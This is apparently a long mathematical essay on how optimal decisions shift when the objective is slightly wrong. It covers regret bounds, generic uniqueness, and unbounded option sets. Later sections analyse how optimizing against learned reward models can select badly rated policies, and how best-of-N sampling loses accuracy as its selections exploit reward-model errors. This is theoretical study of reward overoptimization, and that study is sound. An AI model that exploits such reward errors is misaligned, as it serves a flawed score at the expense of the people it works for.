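A choice between two roads with the same endpoints illustrates the practical effect. The data are 20 observations of a single feature, with values between 0 and 2, and of each road's cost, which depends nonlinearly on the feature. The planner fits a straight line to each road's costs and takes the road with the lower predicted cost. Lines fitted by least squares follow the data closely, but they cross far from the point where the cheaper road changes. For feature values between these two points, the planner takes the wrong road. Lines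 fitted to minimize the loss from choosing the wrong road fit the data poorly, yet they select the right road in all 20 cases. Many pairs of lines do equally well if they cross at a feature value between 0.8 and 0.9.

Such a loss is hard to minimize. On a polygon, most small changes in the prediction leave the decision unchanged, so the loss is flat with sudden steps, and its slope does not show which way to adjust the prediction. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a convex function that is never smaller than the loss. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, 2019) explains that, because of the discontinuity, standard results on how training performance carries over to new cases do not apply, and derives new bounds. These bounds scale poorly with the number of dimensions for general convex option sets, but improve greatly if the option set is strongly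 convex, meaning that its boundary curves everywhere.

### Conditions that prevent jumps

Curvature helps because it makes the best option unique. Suppose that M is upper hemicontinuous at θ₀ and that x₀ is the only best option there. Choose any distance r > 0. By upper hemicontinuity, once θ is close enough to θ₀, every best option at θ lies within r of some member of M(θ₀). The only such member is x₀. So every best option at θ lies within r of x₀, and since r was arbitrary, any selection of best options converges to x₀ as θ approaches θ₀. ∎

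The proof requires uniqueness only at θ₀. Ties may occur at nearby values of θ, but all the tied options are close to x₀.

A common way to guarantee uniqueness is to assume a convex option set and a strictly quasi-concave objective. Strict quasi-concavity means that a mixture of two different options always scores more than the worse of the two:

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) > min{f(x), f(y)} whenever x ≠ y and 0 < λ < 1.

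Suppose x and y were different best options, both with score m. Their midpoint would be available because the option set is convex, and it would score more than m, which is impossible. So there is at most one best option. If the other conditions of the maximum theorem also hold at every θ, the best option exists and varies continuously with θ.

If the score in the line example is changed to θx − kx²/2, with k > 0, the best option becomes θ/k, or the nearest endpoint if θ/k lies outside the segment. The choice now varies continuously with θ, but it can still change quickly. With k = 0.01, it goes from −1 to 1 as θ rises from −0.01 to 0.01.

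This argument requires a convex option set. The score −(x − θ)² is strictly quasi-concave on the line, but if the only options are −1 and 1, they tie at θ = 0 and the choice jumps there. With any finite option set, the choice either stays the same or jumps as θ varies continuously.

A linear score in two or more dimensions is not strictly quasi-concave, because it is constant along lines perpendicular to c. A curved option set can still make the best option unique. If the boundary contains no straight segment, the midpoint of two different best options lies in the interior. Moving slightly from there in the direction of c raises the score, which contradicts the assumption that both options were best. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) obtains stronger guarantees for curved option sets than for sets with flat sides. Even a disc has one exception,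 at c = 0, where every option ties. If c shrinks to zero and then grows in the opposite direction, the best option jumps to the opposite side of the disc.

### How exceptional ties are

In the line example, only one value of θ produces a tie, and a polygon has only as many tied directions as sides. Mathematicians call uniqueness "generic" when ties are this rare, but Bolte and colleagues explain that the word has two meanings. In the first, the exceptions have measure zero, so a parameter drawn from any probability density avoids them with probability 1.

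The second meaning of "generic" is topological. A set is dense if an arbitrarily small change can lead into it from any starting point, and open if each of its members stays in it under small enough changes. A property is generic if the set where it holds contains the intersection of countably many dense open sets. Such a set is called residual. By Baire's theorem, residual sets are dense in the spaces of interest here, including the space of continuous objectives on a compact set with uniform error as the distance.

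The topological and probabilistic meanings of "generic" can conflict. If we list the fractions between 0 and 1 and surround the k-th one with an open interval of length δ/2ᵏ, the union of these intervals is open and dense, but its total length is at most δ. The numbers that lie in this union for every δ = 1, 1/2, 1/3, … form a generic set in the topological sense, but a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 belongs to it with probability zero. Bolte and colleagues note that the conflict disappears for sets built from finitely many polynomial inequalities.

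A theorem of M. K. Fort shows that jumps are exceptional in the topological sense. Talebi (2020), in *Non-statistical rational maps*, states it for correspondences whose values are compact subsets of a compact space. If such a correspondence is upper hemicontinuous everywhere, it is also lower hemicontinuous at generic parameter values, provided Baire's theorem holds for the parameter space. *Ergodic Optimization with Linear Constraints* (2026) gives a version for non-empty compact subsets of a metric space. By the maximum theorem, optimal-choice sets are compact and upper hemicontinuous, so they vary continuously at generic values of θ. Ties can still be common. In the example |θx|, both endpoints are best at every θ except zero, and the optimal-choice set is continuous at all those values.

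Uniqueness becomes generic once the family of objectives is rich enough. Holá and Čapka describe it as well known that most continuous functions on a compact metric space have a unique minimum, and the same holds for maxima, since one can reverse the signs. They credit Kenderov (1984), in *Most of the Optimization Problems have Unique Solution*, and related work with extending the result to problems in which the option set varies too. The proof for a fixed option set is short, and Bachir's follows the same plan:

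1. For each n, let Oₙ contain the objectives under which some option beats, by a positive margin, every option at distance 1/n or more from it.
2. Oₙ is open. If the margin is δ, every objective with uniform error below δ/2 still leaves a positive margin.
3. Oₙ is dense. Take any objective U, one of its best options y and a small δ > 0, and subtract δ times the distance to y from every score. The new objective is uniformly close to U, and under it y beats every option at distance 1/n or more by at least δ/n.
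4. An objective that lies in every Oₙ has only one best option. Two best options would both have to lie within 1/n of the option described in step 1, and so within 2/n of each other, for every n.

Step 3 subtracts a distance from the objective, which a narrower family of objectives may not allow. Bachir proves the result for several narrower families, including affine functions and polynomials up to a given degree. These families must separate the options, meaning that for any two options, some objective in the family gives them different values. The family |θx| does not separate −1 and 1, because every objective in it gives them the same value.

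For linear objectives on a compact convex set, Bolte and colleagues show that the optimal choice is unique for generic c, in both senses. The optimal value is a convex function of c, so it is differentiable at generic c in both senses. As noted above, it is differentiable at c exactly when the optimal choice is unique.

Cox (2018), in *Almost Sure Uniqueness of a Global Minimum Without Convexity*, considers objectives that depend smoothly on random data with a continuous distribution. The main condition is that, for every pair of different options with equal scores, either a small move improves one of the options or a small change in the data changes the difference between their scores. The best option is then unique with probability 1.

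This condition can fail when the problem has a symmetry. One of Cox's applications is fitting a mixture of several normal distributions to data. Swapping the labels of two components leaves the fit unchanged, so several parameter choices tie for the best fit whatever the data. Cox removes these ties by requiring the component means to be in increasing order, then proves uniqueness when the number of components is at most the square root of the number of observations.

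The exceptions can be sparser than either definition of generic requires. Ergodic optimization looks for the long-run behaviour of a dynamical system that maximizes a function's average. In *Typical Uniqueness in Ergodic Optimization*, Jenkinson, Li and colleagues (2025) show that for a broad class of function spaces, the functions with more than one best long-run behaviour lie within a countable collection of hypersurfaces, which have one dimension fewer than the space around them. The objectives that produce ties on a polygon have the same structure, since they lie on the finitely many rays that separate the wedges.

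### Near-ties and the size of the lead

Generic uniqueness holds at typical parameter values, but a continuous path between two such values may have to pass through an exceptional one. If θ moves continuously from −1 to 1, it must pass through zero, and a direction that turns from one wedge of a polygon to the next must cross the ray between them. Even at a typical value, a small error in the objective can change the choice if the best option is only slightly better than another.

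Suppose that under U the option x* scores at least g more than every other option, where g > 0. Let V differ from U by at most ε at every option. Then for every other option x,

V(x*) ≥ U(x*) − ε ≥ U(x) + g − ε ≥ V(x) + g − 2ε.

Suppose x* leads every other option by at least g, and the new objective V differs from the old one by at most ε at each option. The lead can shrink by at most 2ε, so if ε is less than g/2, x* is still the only best option under V. No larger bound works in general. If the runner-up trails by exactly g, lowering the score of x* by g/2 and raising the runner-up's by g/2 produces a tie, and larger changes of this kind reverse the order. With scores of 10, 9.9 and 3, the lead is 0.1, so the choice is guaranteed to stay the same only if every score changes by less than 0.05. Larger changes need not alter the choice, since adding 100 to every score leaves the order as it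 was.

On a polygon, only the corners need to be compared. In the budget example with returns of 1.01 and 1.00, the lead is 0.01, so the choice stays optimal if the error in each return is below 0.005. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) uses a similar margin for predicted costs, the "distance to degeneracy", which is the distance from a predicted cost vector to the nearest one that produces a tie. If the true cost vector is closer to the prediction than this, the decision based on the prediction is optimal for the true costs. For predicted returns of 1.01 and 1.00, the distance is 0.01/√2, or about 0.007. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers the higher return by 0.005 and raises the lower one by 0.005, which matches the g/2 bound.

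When the options form a continuum and the score is continuous, x* usually has no positive lead over all the alternatives, because options close to it score almost as well. But if x* leads every option at distance r or more by at least g(r), a uniform error below g(r)/2 still keeps the choice within r of x*. Bolte and colleagues prove that for almost every linear objective on a compact convex set, g(r) is at least δr² for some positive δ. Halving the permitted movement then reduces the guaranteed safe error to a quarter. The constant δ depends on the objective and can be very small. For the score θx − kx²/2 with θ = 0 and k = 0.01, x* leads the options at distance 0.1 by only 0.00005, so the error must be below 0.000025 to guarantee that the choice moves by less than 0.1.

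A large menu can also make the lead small. If N options have independent scores drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average lead of the best over the runner-up is 1/(N + 1). With a million options, this is about one millionth, although an exact tie has probability zero. But if the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average lead is 1 for any N of at least two.

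## How much is lost by optimizing a slightly wrong objective

The uniform error ε limits how far the optimal value can move, and the best option's lead determines whether the choice can change. To calculate the loss, let x* be a best option under the true objective U, and let y be an option that maximizes the specified objective V. Choosing y instead of x* loses U(x*) − U(y), which machine-learning researchers usually call regret.

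Write e(x) = V(x) − U(x) for the error at option x. It is positive if V overrates the option and negative if V underrates it. Since U = V − e,

U(x*) − U(y) = e(y) − e(x*) − (V(y) − V(x*)).

The last term in parentheses is never negative, because y maximizes V. Leaving it out gives

U(x*) − U(y) ≤ e(y) − e(x*) ≤ 2ε.

The loss is at most the error at the chosen option minus the error at the truly best one. Both errors lie between −ε and ε, so the loss is at most 2ε.

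Like the bound on the optimal value, this one requires no continuity, compactness or distance between options. It requires only that x* and y exist, and it holds even with ties under either objective. The choice can therefore jump a long way while the loss stays small. In the line example with slopes of 0.01 and −0.01, the choice crosses the whole segment, but the loss is at most 0.04 by the bound. The actual loss is 0.02. The bound is larger because it does not account for the fact that −1 scores 0.02 higher than 1 under V.

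The loss can be bounded even when V has no maximum. Suppose the options are 1, 2, 3 and so on, U is zero everywhere, and V(n) = ε(1 − 1/n). Then V has no maximum, although U has one and V is within ε of U everywhere. *Non-existence of perturbed solutions under a second-order sufficient condition* (2022) deals with a subtler form of this problem, in which the original solution passes a standard second-derivative test. In practice, a search stops at some option y for which V(y) is within a small amount η of V's least upper bound. The same calculation gives a loss of at most 2ε + η.

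The argument applies to any two options, not just the best ones. If V(y) ≥ V(x), then U(y) is at most 2ε below U(x). So a search through thousands of options, each scoring higher under V than the one before, ends at most 2ε below its starting point under U. The errors do not add up, because the bound applies directly to the first and last options.

### Why the factor of 2 is there

If the specified objective V differs from the true objective U by at most ε for every option, the optimal value changes by at most ε, but the loss from maximizing V can be 2ε. Suppose two options have true scores U = (2ε, 0) and specified scores V = (ε, ε). V is ε too low for the first option and ε too high for the second. The two tie under V, so someone maximizing V may choose the second and lose 2ε.

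The loss can be arbitrarily close to 2ε even without a tie. If U = (2ε − δ, 0) and V = (ε − δ, ε) for some small δ > 0, V still differs from U by ε on each option, but the second option is now the only maximizer of V. Choosing it loses 2ε − δ.

For many pairs of objectives, however, the bound 2ε far exceeds the actual loss. If V = U + 100, the uniform error is 100, but the loss is zero because the error is the same at every option and cancels when options are compared. If V = 3U, the errors do not cancel, but the loss is still zero because V ranks the options in the same order as U. One can therefore tighten the bound by shifting V by a constant and multiplying it by a positive number to fit U as closely as possible, then using the remaining uniform error as ε.

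A reward function scores each step an agent takes, and a policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Measures of the difference between reward functions are often designed so that a small difference means a small loss from optimizing the wrong one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) measures the distance between standardized versions of two reward functions and uses it to bound the loss from following the best policy for the wrong one. The bound tends to zero as the distance does.

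*STARC* (2023) derives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss over all pairs of policies that tie or come in the wrong order under the specified reward. If the specified reward gives every policy the same value, the worst-case loss is the whole difference in true reward between the best and worst policies.

### How far the choice can move

A small loss implies a small change of choice only if options far from x* are clearly worse. Suppose, as with the lead of δr² described earlier, that U falls by at least cd² at every distance d from x*, for some c > 0. If y lies at distance d, then cd² ≤ 2ε, so

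d ≤ √(2ε/c).

When ε = 0.005, the choice moves by at most 0.1 if c = 1, but it can move by as much as 10 if c = 0.0001.

The square root is unavoidable, even for concave objectives on a line. Let U(x) = −cx², and let V(x) be the smaller of −ε and ε − cx². V is always within ε of U, but every x up to a distance of √(2ε/c) from zero maximizes V.

*Quantitative Stability of Variational Systems* (Attouch and Wets, 1988) develops a general theory of such bounds. One of its examples compares the costs θ|x| + x²/2 and θ|x − θ| + x²/2, where θ > 0. The two costs never differ by more than θ², but the first is lowest at x = 0 and the second at x = θ. When θ = 0.01, an error of at most 0.0001 in the cost moves the optimal choice by 0.01.

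The theory also covers changes to the option set, where the optimal choice can again move in proportion to the square root of the change. In one example, the options are the points on a line segment, and the best option is the point nearest the origin. Two such segments share an endpoint and meet at an angle whose sine is 0.1. Each segment lies within 0.02 of the other, but their best options are 0.1 apart.

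The bound improves if U has a sharp peak instead of a rounded one. If U falls by at least kd at distance d from its maximizer, then kd ≤ 2ε, so the choice moves by at most 2ε/k, which is proportional to the error.

A limit on the slope of the error helps too. Suppose e changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then e(y) − e(x*) ≤ Ld, and combining this with the fall of at least cd² gives cd² ≤ Ld. So

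d ≤ L/c, and the loss is at most L²/c.

For example, let U(x) = −x² on the segment from −100 to 100, and let V(x) = U(x) + 0.01x. The uniform error is 1, reached at the ends of the segment. This alone guarantees only that the loss is at most 2 and that the choice moves by at most about 1.41. But the error changes by at most L = 0.01 per unit of x, and U falls from its peak by at least c = 1 times the squared distance, so the choice moves by at most 0.01 and the loss is at most 0.0001. The first bounds are loose because the large errors occur far from the peak, where they do not affect the choice.

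In this example the choice moves by 0.005, half the bound. Attouch and Wets prove the tighter bound L/(2c) for adding a linear term to any objective that is at least as curved as −cx² everywhere. *Quadratic convergence of an SQP method for some optimization problems* (2025) proves the same bound for quadratic problems with constraints. Without that curvature assumption, the choice can move by the full L/c. For example, if the only options are 0 and L/c, with true scores 0 and −L²/c, an error with slope L is just enough to make them tie.

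If the true objective U has a sharp peak and the error in the objective has a small enough slope, the optimal choice does not move at all. Suppose U falls by at least kd at distance d from its maximizer, while the error changes by at most Ld. A choice at distance d can then maximize the wrong objective only if kd ≤ Ld, which requires d = 0 when L is less than k. A linear objective on a polygon has such a peak when a single corner is its unique maximizer.

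All these bounds assume something about the shape of U, which usually nobody has written down. A bound that depends on the shape of V instead is easier to check. If V falls by at least cd² at distance d from y, then the margin V(y) − V(x*), which the first proof left out, is at least cd², where d is the distance from y to x*. Including this margin makes the loss at most Ld − cd², which is never more than L²/(4c). This bound still requires a limit L on the slope of the error, but the curvature can be measured on V.

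The curvature condition must hold across the whole option set. Suppose U has a second peak 50 units away that is only 0.001 lower than the first. Then c can be at most 0.001/50², or 0.0000004. With ε = 0.005, the distance bound is about 158 units, so it does not rule out a jump to the second peak, although the loss is still at most 0.01.

### Small average error, total loss

The 2ε bound requires a limit on the error at every option, or at least at x* and y. A limit on the average error is much weaker, as the narrow spikes in the earlier table showed for the optimal value. Suppose there are a million options, the best of which has a true score of 1. V equals U everywhere except at one option, which has a true score of 0 and a specified score of 2. The average error is only two millionths, but that option maximizes V, so the chooser gets 0 instead of 1.

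The uniform error in this example is 2, so the 2ε bound holds but guarantees nothing useful. A sample of a thousand options would miss the bad one 99.9 percent of the time, and V would then appear perfect.

Maximizing V favors options whose scores V overestimates, so the chosen option's error can be much larger than the average error. Suppose V adds to each of the million scores an independent error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The average size of the errors is about 0.08, but if all the options are equally good, the one that maximizes V has an error of about 0.49. If one option were instead better than all the rest by 0.3, some other option would usually still have a higher V.

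A bound on the average error gives some protection, depending on the weights. If an option has weight w in the average, and the average error is a, the error at that option is at most a/w. With a million equally weighted options, an average error of two millionths allows an error of 2 at any one of them. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.01 in this case would require an average error below one hundred-millionth.

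Statistical learning theory bounds the uniform error directly. The options are classifiers, rules that sort cases into classes. The learner wants the lowest error rate on new cases but can only measure error rates on a sample, and so picks the classifier that does best on the sample. *A second look at the theory of generalization* and *empirical risk minimization*, two sets of teaching notes, both give the resulting version of the 2ε bound. The chosen classifier's true error rate exceeds the lowest available one by at most twice the largest gap between any classifier's sample error rate and its true error rate.

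The largest gap can be kept small because every example tests every classifier. For K classifiers and n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that some gap exceeds ε with probability at most 2K·exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 classifiers, about 6,800 examples are enough to keep all the gaps below 0.03 with 99 percent probability, which limits the loss to 0.06. A million classifiers need only about 10,600 examples. For infinitely many classifiers, *A second look at the theory of generalization* replaces K with a count of the different ways they can label a finite sample.

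Judging options one at a time is much harder. If each observation gives the score of a single option, 10,600 observations leave nearly all of a million options unexamined.

### Learned reward functions

Developers of AI systems face this harder problem when they optimize a system against a reward model, a function that predicts how good an answer or action is. They fit the reward model to a limited set of human judgements. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) examines what a low error on the data implies about the resulting system.

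The agent has finitely many possible situations and actions. The training data come from a fixed probability distribution over situation-action pairs. The error of the learned reward is its average distance from the true reward under that distribution, divided by the true reward's range. The loss is measured as a fraction of the difference in value between the best and worst policies.

Suppose some policy has a loss of at least 0.9, and the pairs it could ever visit have a total probability below 0.001 in the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that some learned reward then has an error below 0.001 but makes this bad policy optimal. The same holds for any other values in place of 0.9 and 0.001. One such reward equals the highest true reward on every pair the bad policy could visit, and equals the true reward on all other pairs. No policy can then collect more than the bad one. The error is at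 most 1 on the changed pairs and zero elsewhere, so its average is below 0.001. The example with a million options is the special case with one situation and one decision.

This result shows only that low error permits such a reward function. A training method may not find it, and a method that favours simple functions might avoid it. Fluri and colleagues also prove that if every pair has positive probability in the data, a low enough average error guarantees a low loss. But the required error shrinks with the smallest of those probabilities, for the same reason that a/w grows as w shrinks. Collecting the data differently may not help when there are many bad options, since among a million of them at least one must have a weight of one millionth or less.

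A common safeguard is to penalize a policy for departing from a reference policy, such as the model before optimization. Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures can occur even with this penalty.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure how the loss depends on the data when a language model chooses a response to a prompt, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They assume only that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the responses the language model would normally produce, is at most s². If the language model produces a response with probability p, the squared error on that response is at most s²/p, so the error is at most s/√p. With s = 0.01, the error on a response of probability 1/10,000 can be as large as 1.

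Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues compare a method's result with that of a target policy, and define the target's coverage C. If the target always gives one response, C is 1/p, so rare targets have high values of C. For any method of choosing responses and any attainable C of at least 16, they prove that there is a true reward and a reward model for which the loss is at least

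¼√(C·s²).

With C = 10,000 and s = 0.01, the loss is at least 0.25. No other way of using the same reward model can avoid this loss in every case.

They then analyse best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the language model and returns the one that scores highest under the reward model. A larger N makes the sample more likely to include an excellent response, but also more likely to include a rare response with a large error. Apart from constants and logarithms, their upper bound on the loss is the sum of a term that shrinks like C/N and a term that grows like s√N. For some problems the loss does grow like s√N.

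Even with the best N, the guaranteed loss is of order s^(2/3), not s. If s is 0.001, that is 0.01, again apart from constants and logarithms. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, best-of-N at first answered more problems correctly than the unaided model as N grew, but then its accuracy fell, although the reward model's scores for the selected answers were high.

### Penalizing uncertainty

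The loss is at most e(y) − e(x*), so one way to limit it is to use a V that never overrates an option. Then e(y) is at most zero, and the loss is at most −e(x*), the amount by which V underrates the best option. Underestimates at other options do not affect this bound, however large they are.

This is the principle behind pessimism, which means choosing the option with the highest lower bound, a value its true score is very likely to exceed, instead of the highest estimated score. Suppose option A has averaged 0.80 over thousands of trials, which puts its true average within 0.01 of that figure, while option B has scored 1 in its only trial and could have any average from 0 to 1. B has the higher estimate, but pessimism selects A because A's lower bound is 0.79 and B's is 0. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses a similar comparison to explain why ordinary maximization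 needs good data on every option, while pessimism needs good data only on the option one hopes to match.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) has an example with four actions and two relevant features. The first feature lowers the true reward by 1 and the second raises it by 0.1. Action 1 has both features, action 2 only the first, action 3 neither, and action 4 only the second, so their true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1.

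The data contain many comparisons of actions 1 and 2 but only one of actions 2 and 3. Human judgements in this model are noisy, so action 2 wins that single comparison with a probability of about 0.27. If it does, the reward function that best fits the data gives the first feature a positive value, and maximizing that function can select action 1 or 2 instead of action 4, with a loss of at least 1. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however many times actions 1 and 2 are compared. With pessimism, the loss shrinks to zero as these comparisons accumulate, because they measure the second feature, which is the only difference between actions 3 and 4, and the poorly measured first feature no longer leads to the choice of action 1 or 2.

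Huang and colleagues apply the same principle to choosing among a language model's responses. Their method limits how far the choice can depart from the model's usual responses. With a suitable setting, its loss is of order √(C·s²), which matches their lower bound apart from a constant. Drawing more samples does not weaken this guarantee.

Pessimism has drawbacks. If the best option is poorly measured, its lower bound is low and the guarantee is weak, so a pessimistic chooser may pass over a real improvement. The lower bounds must also be valid, which requires knowing roughly how wrong the reward model could be. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) points out that this includes errors that remain because no function the learner considers fits the true reward exactly. A worst-case allowance for these errors may be too crude to be useful.

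### Leaving something out

An objective can also be wrong because it omits something. Let U = V + h, where h(x) is what the omitted consideration contributes to the true score of option x. The error is then −h, and the central inequality becomes

U(x*) − U(y) ≤ h(x*) − h(y).

The loss from the omission is therefore at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of h over the whole option set. If h is the same for every option, leaving it out does no harm, however large it is. A consideration with a weight of 0.01 can change a score by at most 0.01 if it is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, but by as much as 100 on a scale from 0 to 10,000. On an unbounded scale, there may be no limit.

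Experience with familiar options can hide this range. Suppose a firm chooses suppliers by price alone, although late deliveries also cost it money. Delays by its past suppliers have cost between 1 and 3 per order, so ignoring them could lose at most 2. The firm then considers a larger list. One supplier charges 100 and causes delays that cost 1, while another charges 95 and causes delays that cost 500. The firm picks the second because its price is lower, and pays 595 in total instead of 101.

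The specified objective has no penalty for a large delay, so a price advantage of 5 outweighs a delay cost of 499. Several small omissions can also add up. If ten omitted considerations can each change the score by up to 0.1, the loss can reach 1 when all ten favour the same rejected option.

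## What goes wrong when the option set is unbounded

An error of 0.01x is harmless when x ranges from 0 to 10, but on a long enough range it can outweigh everything else in the objective. Berge's theorem excludes such cases by requiring compact option sets, which in ordinary space must be bounded. Without that requirement, the specified objective may have no best option, the optimal value may jump, or the choice may grow without bound even as the error shrinks. Each can happen without the other two, and not all of them reduce the true value.

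### An error that outgrows the objective

Let the options be the numbers from 0 to M, and let

U(x) = 2x/(1 + x²) and V(x) = U(x) + 0.01x.

The true objective U rises to its maximum of 1 at x = 1, then falls towards 0 roughly like 2/x. The specified objective V peaks at about 1.01 near x = 1.01, falls to about 0.28 near x = 14, and then rises without bound because U falls more slowly than 0.01x rises. The option that maximizes V therefore depends on where the range ends.

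| M | V at its first peak | V at M | Choice | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.010 | 0.300 | 1.01 | 0.99995 |
| 98 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 1.01 | 0.99995 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1.020 | 100 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1.010 | 10.002 | 1,000 | 0.002 |

Until M reaches about 99, the error barely reduces the true value. Beyond that, the choice jumps to the far end of the range and the true value falls to about 0.02. With a smaller error, the jump still happens, but at a larger M. If the slope of the error is δ instead of 0.01, the choice jumps at about M = 1/δ − 1, so a slope of 0.001 has little effect until M reaches about 999.

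On [0, ∞), V is unbounded above for every δ > 0, so it has no maximum, although the maximum of U is 1. Every condition of Berge's theorem except compactness still holds, since U(x) + δx is jointly continuous in x and δ and the option set does not depend on δ. On any bounded interval [0, B], V differs from U by at most δB, which goes to zero with δ. With δ = 0.01, someone who compared V with U only on the options from 0 to 10 would find no error above 0.1 and would see that maximizing V there gives a nearly optimal result under U.

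The leap also depends on how the chooser searches. A search that starts at 0 and takes only small uphill steps stops at 1.01, because V then falls for a long way. Only a search that compares distant options finds the higher scores beyond 99.

### Each failure on its own

This example combines all three failures on the half-line. To see each one separately, first let U be zero everywhere on the half-line and let V(x) = εx/(1 + x). V has no best option, because its scores approach ε without reaching it. But the optimal value moves only from 0 to ε, and no choice loses anything, since all options are equally good under U.

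The optimal value can also jump by itself. Let U still be zero everywhere, and let Vₖ(x) be x/k up to x = k and 1 from there on. On any bounded interval, the gap between Vₖ and U shrinks to zero as k grows. But every option from k upwards is best under Vₖ and gives a value of 1, while the optimal value under U is 0. Since every option is best under U, the loss is again zero and no choice can leave the original optimal-choice set.

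In the third case, the choice goes to infinity while the optimal value converges. Let the options be the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, …, with U(0) = 1 and U(n) = 1 − 1/n for n ≥ 1, so the only best option is 0. For a given n ≥ 1, let Vₙ equal U except that it adds 2/n to the score of option n. Then Vₙ(n) = 1 + 1/n, which beats every other option, so the choice moves from 0 to n. As n grows, the uniform error 2/n shrinks to zero and the choice moves ever further away, but the loss in U is only 1/n. With n = 1,000, an error of 0.002 moves the choice by 1,000 places and lowers U by 0.001.

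This could not happen on a compact option set. If the objective is continuous, then for any given distance, a unique best option beats all options farther away than that by at least some fixed positive margin, so small enough errors cannot make any of them best. Here option 0 beats every other option, but it beats option n by only 1/n, so no fixed positive margin holds against all the distant options.

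When the option set is unbounded, the optimal value can rise suddenly as θ moves away from θ₀ if distant options score well under the new objective but not under the old one. It cannot drop suddenly, because the half of Berge's proof that rules out a drop does not depend on compactness. *Continuity of Minima* (Feinberg and Kasyanov, 2014) gives this half as a separate result for option sets that need not be compact.

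### Why uniform closeness is hard to meet

The bound of 2ε on the loss does not require compactness, so a small uniform error keeps the loss small even if the option set is unbounded and the choice moves far away. This is why moving to option n causes little loss. In the first example, by contrast, the uniform error is 0.01M, which grows with the range. At M = 100, the error at the chosen option exceeds the error at the best option by 0.99, and the loss is 0.98.

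True value is therefore lost because it is difficult to keep the error uniformly small. On an unbounded range, any mistake in a rate, however small, produces an unbounded error. Suppose each unit of a product brings a benefit of 1 and costs 1.005, so the best output is zero. If the specified objective understates the cost by 1 percent, each unit appears to yield a profit of about 0.005, and more output always looks better. But each unit actually loses 0.005, so a million units lose 5,000. The loss has no limit here, whereas in the first example it cannot exceed 1, because U stays between 0 and 1.

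Limiting how much a doubtful term can contribute restores the bound. If the first example's V adds 0.01x only up to a maximum of 0.5, the uniform error is at most 0.5 on the whole half-line. Options from 14 onwards score at most 0.54, so the choice stays at 1.01. The limit works because it is smaller than the drop in U from its peak to its values far away.

### Objectives that fall without limit

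Another protection comes from the shape of the objective. An objective is coercive if it falls without limit as options go to infinity, so that for any given score, all options beyond some distance score less. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a continuous coercive objective on a non-empty closed option set always has a best option:

1. Pick any option x₀ and keep only the options that score at least as much as x₀.
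2. These options form a closed set, because the objective is continuous and the option set is closed. They form a bounded set, because the objective is coercive. So they form a compact set.
3. By the extreme value theorem, one of them is best among those kept. It also beats every discarded option, since those score less than x₀.

The same error of 0.01x causes little loss when U(x) = −(x − 1)² on the whole line. The specified objective V(x) = −(x − 1)² + 0.01x has its maximum at x = 1.005, so the loss is 0.005² = 0.000025. The uniform error is infinite, as it was for 2x/(1 + x²) on the half-line, but here the error doesn't matter far away because U falls faster than the error grows. With a general slope δ, the choice moves by δ/2 and the loss is δ²/4, which is only 0.25 even when δ = 1.

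Coercivity guarantees that a best option still exists only when the error grows more slowly than the objective falls. If the error is 0.01x³, V rises without limit as x grows, so no best option exists.

A variant of the 2ε bound covers errors that grow. Let D(x) = U(x*) − U(x) be the loss from choosing x, and suppose that for some κ below 1 the error at every option satisfies

|V(x) − U(x)| ≤ ε + κD(x).

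The error may then be large at an option, provided the option is bad enough. If y maximizes V, the loss is at most the error at y minus the error at x*, so

D(y) ≤ ε + κD(y) + ε, and therefore D(y) ≤ 2ε/(1 − κ).

With κ = 1/2, this guarantees a loss of at most 4ε on any option set, bounded or not. In the quadratic example, subtracting the constant 0.01 from V changes no choice and leaves an error of at most 0.01d at distance d from the best option. Since 0.01d never exceeds 0.00005 + d²/2, the condition holds with ε = 0.00005 and κ = 1/2, and the loss is at most 0.0002. For U(x) = 2x/(1 + x²) on the half-line, no such ε and κ exist, because D never exceeds 1 while the error grows without limit.

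### Compactness at each parameter is not enough

Coercivity guarantees a best option for one objective. For the optimal value and choices to be stable, a whole family of objectives must keep good options from escaping, and it is not enough that each objective does so separately. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk (2012), in *Berge's Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets*, point to a counterexample by Luque-Vásquez and Hernández-Lerma, and Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2018), in *An example showing that A-lower semi-continuity is essential for minimax continuity theorems*, write it out. The original minimizes a cost. With the sign reversed, the options are the numbers x ≥ 0, and the score is

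- −1 − x, if θ ≤ 0, or if θ > 0 and x < 1/(2θ);
- −(2θ + 1)(1/θ − x), if θ > 0 and x lies between 1/(2θ) and 1/θ;
- 1/θ − x, if θ > 0 and x > 1/θ.

At θ = 0, the score falls steadily from −1 at x = 0, so the best option is 0. At θ = 0.01, the score falls from −1 at x = 0 to −51 at x = 50, climbs to 0 at x = 100, and falls from there on, so the best option is 100. For positive θ, the best option is 1/θ, with a score of 0. As θ falls toward zero, the best option grows without bound while the optimal value stays at 0. At θ = 0, the optimal value drops to −1 and the best option jumps back to 0.

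The score is jointly continuous and, at every θ, coercive, so the options that score above any given level form a compact set, but this set moves away as θ shrinks. On the interval from 0 to B, the score does not change until θ exceeds 1/(2B), so up to that threshold a comparison limited to the interval would find no error. If the objective at θ = 0 is the true one, choosing 1/θ gives a true score of −1 − 1/θ. The loss is 1/θ, which grows as θ approaches the correct value.

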